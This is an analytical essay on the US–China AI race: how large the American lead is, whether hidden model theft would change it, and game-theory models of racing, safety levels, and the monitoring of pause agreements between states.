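Suppose the gap is 30 points, and the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and 4 from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower will take about 12 months to catch up, because its gain from the leader's ideas shrinks as the gap closes (u is 1 and δ is 4/30). An observer who attributes all 5 points to the follower's own research will divide 30 by 5 and estimate six months, half the true time.

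### Estimates of the American lead

An 80,000 Hours estimate puts China's best models about six and a half months behind America's. Gan's follower is six months behind, within the four-to-eight-month range the AI Futures Project proposed.

Public tests compare released models, so if both sides hold back their best ones, the real gap can be larger or smaller than the measured one. Suppose the released models are 6.5 months apart, American companies release theirs three months after finishing them, and Chinese companies release theirs after one month. The best internal models are then 8.5 months apart. But if a Chinese company has secretly stolen an American model that was finished a month ago, the best internal models are one month apart, while the public figure is still 6.5 months.

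Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI development and regulation at GovAI, argued on ChinaTalk in December 2026 that American fears of China go beyond the evidence. She was responding to Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could clearly say how large a lead would be enough. She notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure of general AI capability, consistently shows China well behind. Yet people keep asking whether China has a secret advantage that the tests miss.

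Qian examines six popular reasons for thinking that China is catching up or winning, including its talent, electricity and data. She cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

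She concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical. People who fear losing a race notice the evidence that supports their fear, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down.

Her evidence is strongest against the idea that China has secretly built a better model by itself, because that would take chips and researchers that China seems to lack. It is weaker against the idea of theft, since a thief doesn't need the staff or data that went into the original. A shortage of chips would still limit how widely the thief could use the model, but wouldn't prevent the thief from having it.

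Observers may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real signs of capability because they have already decided that the rival is backward. American analysts did this in 1947, when they trusted old geological surveys over evidence of Soviet uranium production. The missile gap is a better parallel for Qian's argument, since many Americans believed in Soviet missiles that nobody had found.

Both mistakes are harder to make if observers decide beforehand what evidence would change their minds. In the example of the 1,000 rivals, a search that finds no unexplained computing should cut the estimate from 9% to 4%. An observer who believes a clever rival would have hidden the computing perfectly will not lower the estimate at all, but can't treat a successful search as strong evidence either.

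### What is harder to fake

Dust in the air revealed the first Soviet atomic test, and satellite photographs showed that Khrushchev had exaggerated his missile claims. For AI, the nearest equivalents to this physical evidence are chips and the electricity that runs them. Qian calls the supply of advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on China's computing power.

A site's power supply sets a rough upper limit on its computing. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts, a site that can draw 140 megawatts can run at most 100,000 chips. A developer can build an empty hall to look bigger, but it can't easily run more chips than its power supply allows. An observer has to look at particular sites, because national electricity figures are almost useless for estimating AI computing. Even a careful count can miss chips that a company has smuggled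 in or rents abroad.

A rival also can't tell from chips and power use what the computers are doing. A thief has skipped the expensive training stage and may need only a small part of an ordinary data centre to run a few hundred copies of a stolen model. Counting chips is therefore much more useful for limiting estimates of a large research programme than for ruling out a stolen model.

Independent tests give a lower limit on capability, because a model that solves a hard new problem in front of outside testers has shown that it can, whatever its developer claims. A poor result is weaker evidence, because the developer may be concealing some capability.

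Successful operations in the field also set a lower limit on estimates of a rival's capability, because a rival that breaks into a well-defended network has some means of doing so. The victim may not be able to tell what the attacker used, and the attacker may have needed a hundred attempts for one success. The source of the skill may not matter much for estimating what the rival could do next week, but it matters a great deal for estimating what it could do next year.

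Combining these limits usually gives the best estimate. Tests and operations show the minimum the rival can do, and its chips and power set a maximum on how widely it could do it. If the two limits are far apart, the estimate should be a wide range, even if a government would prefer a single number.

Inspections could narrow the range of a rival's estimates. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project for a pause in which the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited facilities. This would make a secret training run much harder to hide. It would be less useful for detecting a theft that had already happened, because inspectors cannot count the copies of a stolen file.

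### Whether better information makes a race safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that rivals can make dangerous mistakes more often when they know each other's true capabilities. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

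A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them, so when e is 1, the rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

First suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own, so all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

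s = μ / (en)

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The table applies the formulas in the paper to two teams. A higher μ means that capability matters more compared with cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
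| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when neither team knows either team's capability. A team that knows only its own capability (private information) takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both teams know both capabilities (public information), the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. However, public information is safer than private information when there is less enmity and μ is low.

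Complete ignorance is hard to imagine in practice, though Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI teams were close to it because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The three cases also treat all the teams alike, and none covers a successful secret theft, which leaves the thief knowing roughly where both sides stand and the victim believing something false.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to this model for two competing states. A state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety, but the better performer doesn't always win. State 1 wins with probability

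e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 leads by 0.5, it wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10.

One study finds that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information unless the race is so decisive that even a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to win. The first effect outweighs the second when luck matters a good deal.

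Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an example of the harm that ignorance can do. American uncertainty about German progress helped to push the work ahead despite the physicists' worries about safety, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. They also cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and so raises the risk. A victim that mistakes a stolen model for the result of fast research could overestimate the thief in this way. But telling the victim the truth might not help much in a decisive race, because the thief is now close behind.

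Theft can also affect the thief's caution. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, if two states are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stolen weights could let the thief catch up without any of the leader's experience in handling the model safely.

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once. In a longer race, information also lets each side slow down if it sees the other doing so. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology at the same fixed speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk ends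 once both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both do. In one of their examples, news must arrive at a rate of at least

rα / (λ − α + β)

to rule out the endless race. Here r is the rate at which firms discount the future, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own development, β is the loss from its rival's, and λ is the risk of disaster. With their values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 1, the rate is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 years if the rates are annual. If λ were 0.6, the longest safe delay would be seven years. A less dangerous technology requires faster news, because racing is more attractive.

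Faster news can also do harm when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and that an irrational firm will never stop. With the same values as before, if a firm takes more than about 2.3 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. With a shorter delay, a rational firm gains by stopping first, since a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

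*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, drops the strong assumption that stopping is permanent, so firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and the firms' maximum speed of 1, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Firms that keep level with it are "pacing". Firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at every opportunity is not. At intermediate risk, both are possible.

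They then assume that rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough. When the risk has the same value λ wherever the leader is ahead of safety, the payoff from secretly speeding up works out as

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b

with a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first part covers the time before the rival notices, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing lasts as long as B(L) is no greater than 1 / (r − g(α − β)), the payoff from continuing to pace.

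With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and time measured in years, pacing survives at λ = 0.6 only if firms deploy their models within about one month. The limit rises to about four months at λ = 0.8 and about seven at λ = 0.9. Pacing fails at any lag if λ is below 0.5, and survives at any lag if λ is 1 or above. These values are only illustrative, but they show that a release gap of a few months could decide whether rivals trust each other enough to slow down.

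Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. The remedy works less well against theft. Their model caps a firm's development speed, so at these values four months of secret racing gains it only two months' worth of full-speed work, whereas a thief can make up nine months in a day. The model also assumes that a hidden system brings neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it, but a real developer can use one for research immediately.

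Gan studies what happens after two countries agree to pause. Each would gain by secretly advancing if the other failed to respond in time. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month and the other country has w months to respond, it catches the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw).

In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A cheat caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating doesn't pay if

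m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w

or about 0.383/w. When w is 12 months, this is 0.032 findings a month, which gives only a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperation, which in the example limits m to 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a response window of at least 6.9 months. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the less time it needs to catch up. That time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It reaches 6.9 in month 18.9, after which neither side's gain from cooperation covers the cost of deterring the other. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8. If both sides did the same verified safety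 research, the agreement would last until month 25.5.

Gan calls his numbers illustrative. He counts the money and staff that monitoring requires, but not the secrets a country may reveal by letting inspectors in. He also assumes that both sides know the size of the gap when the pause begins.

A hidden theft would make that assumption false. Suppose one country has secretly stolen a model that would let it catch up in three months, while the other believes catching up would take 12. They agree on 0.032 findings a month, as in the example. The chance of catching the thief in time is then about 9%, and cheating is worth about 3.0 to the thief on average, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. If the other country knew about the theft, it would want 0.128 findings a month, more than twice what either side would be willing to pay for.
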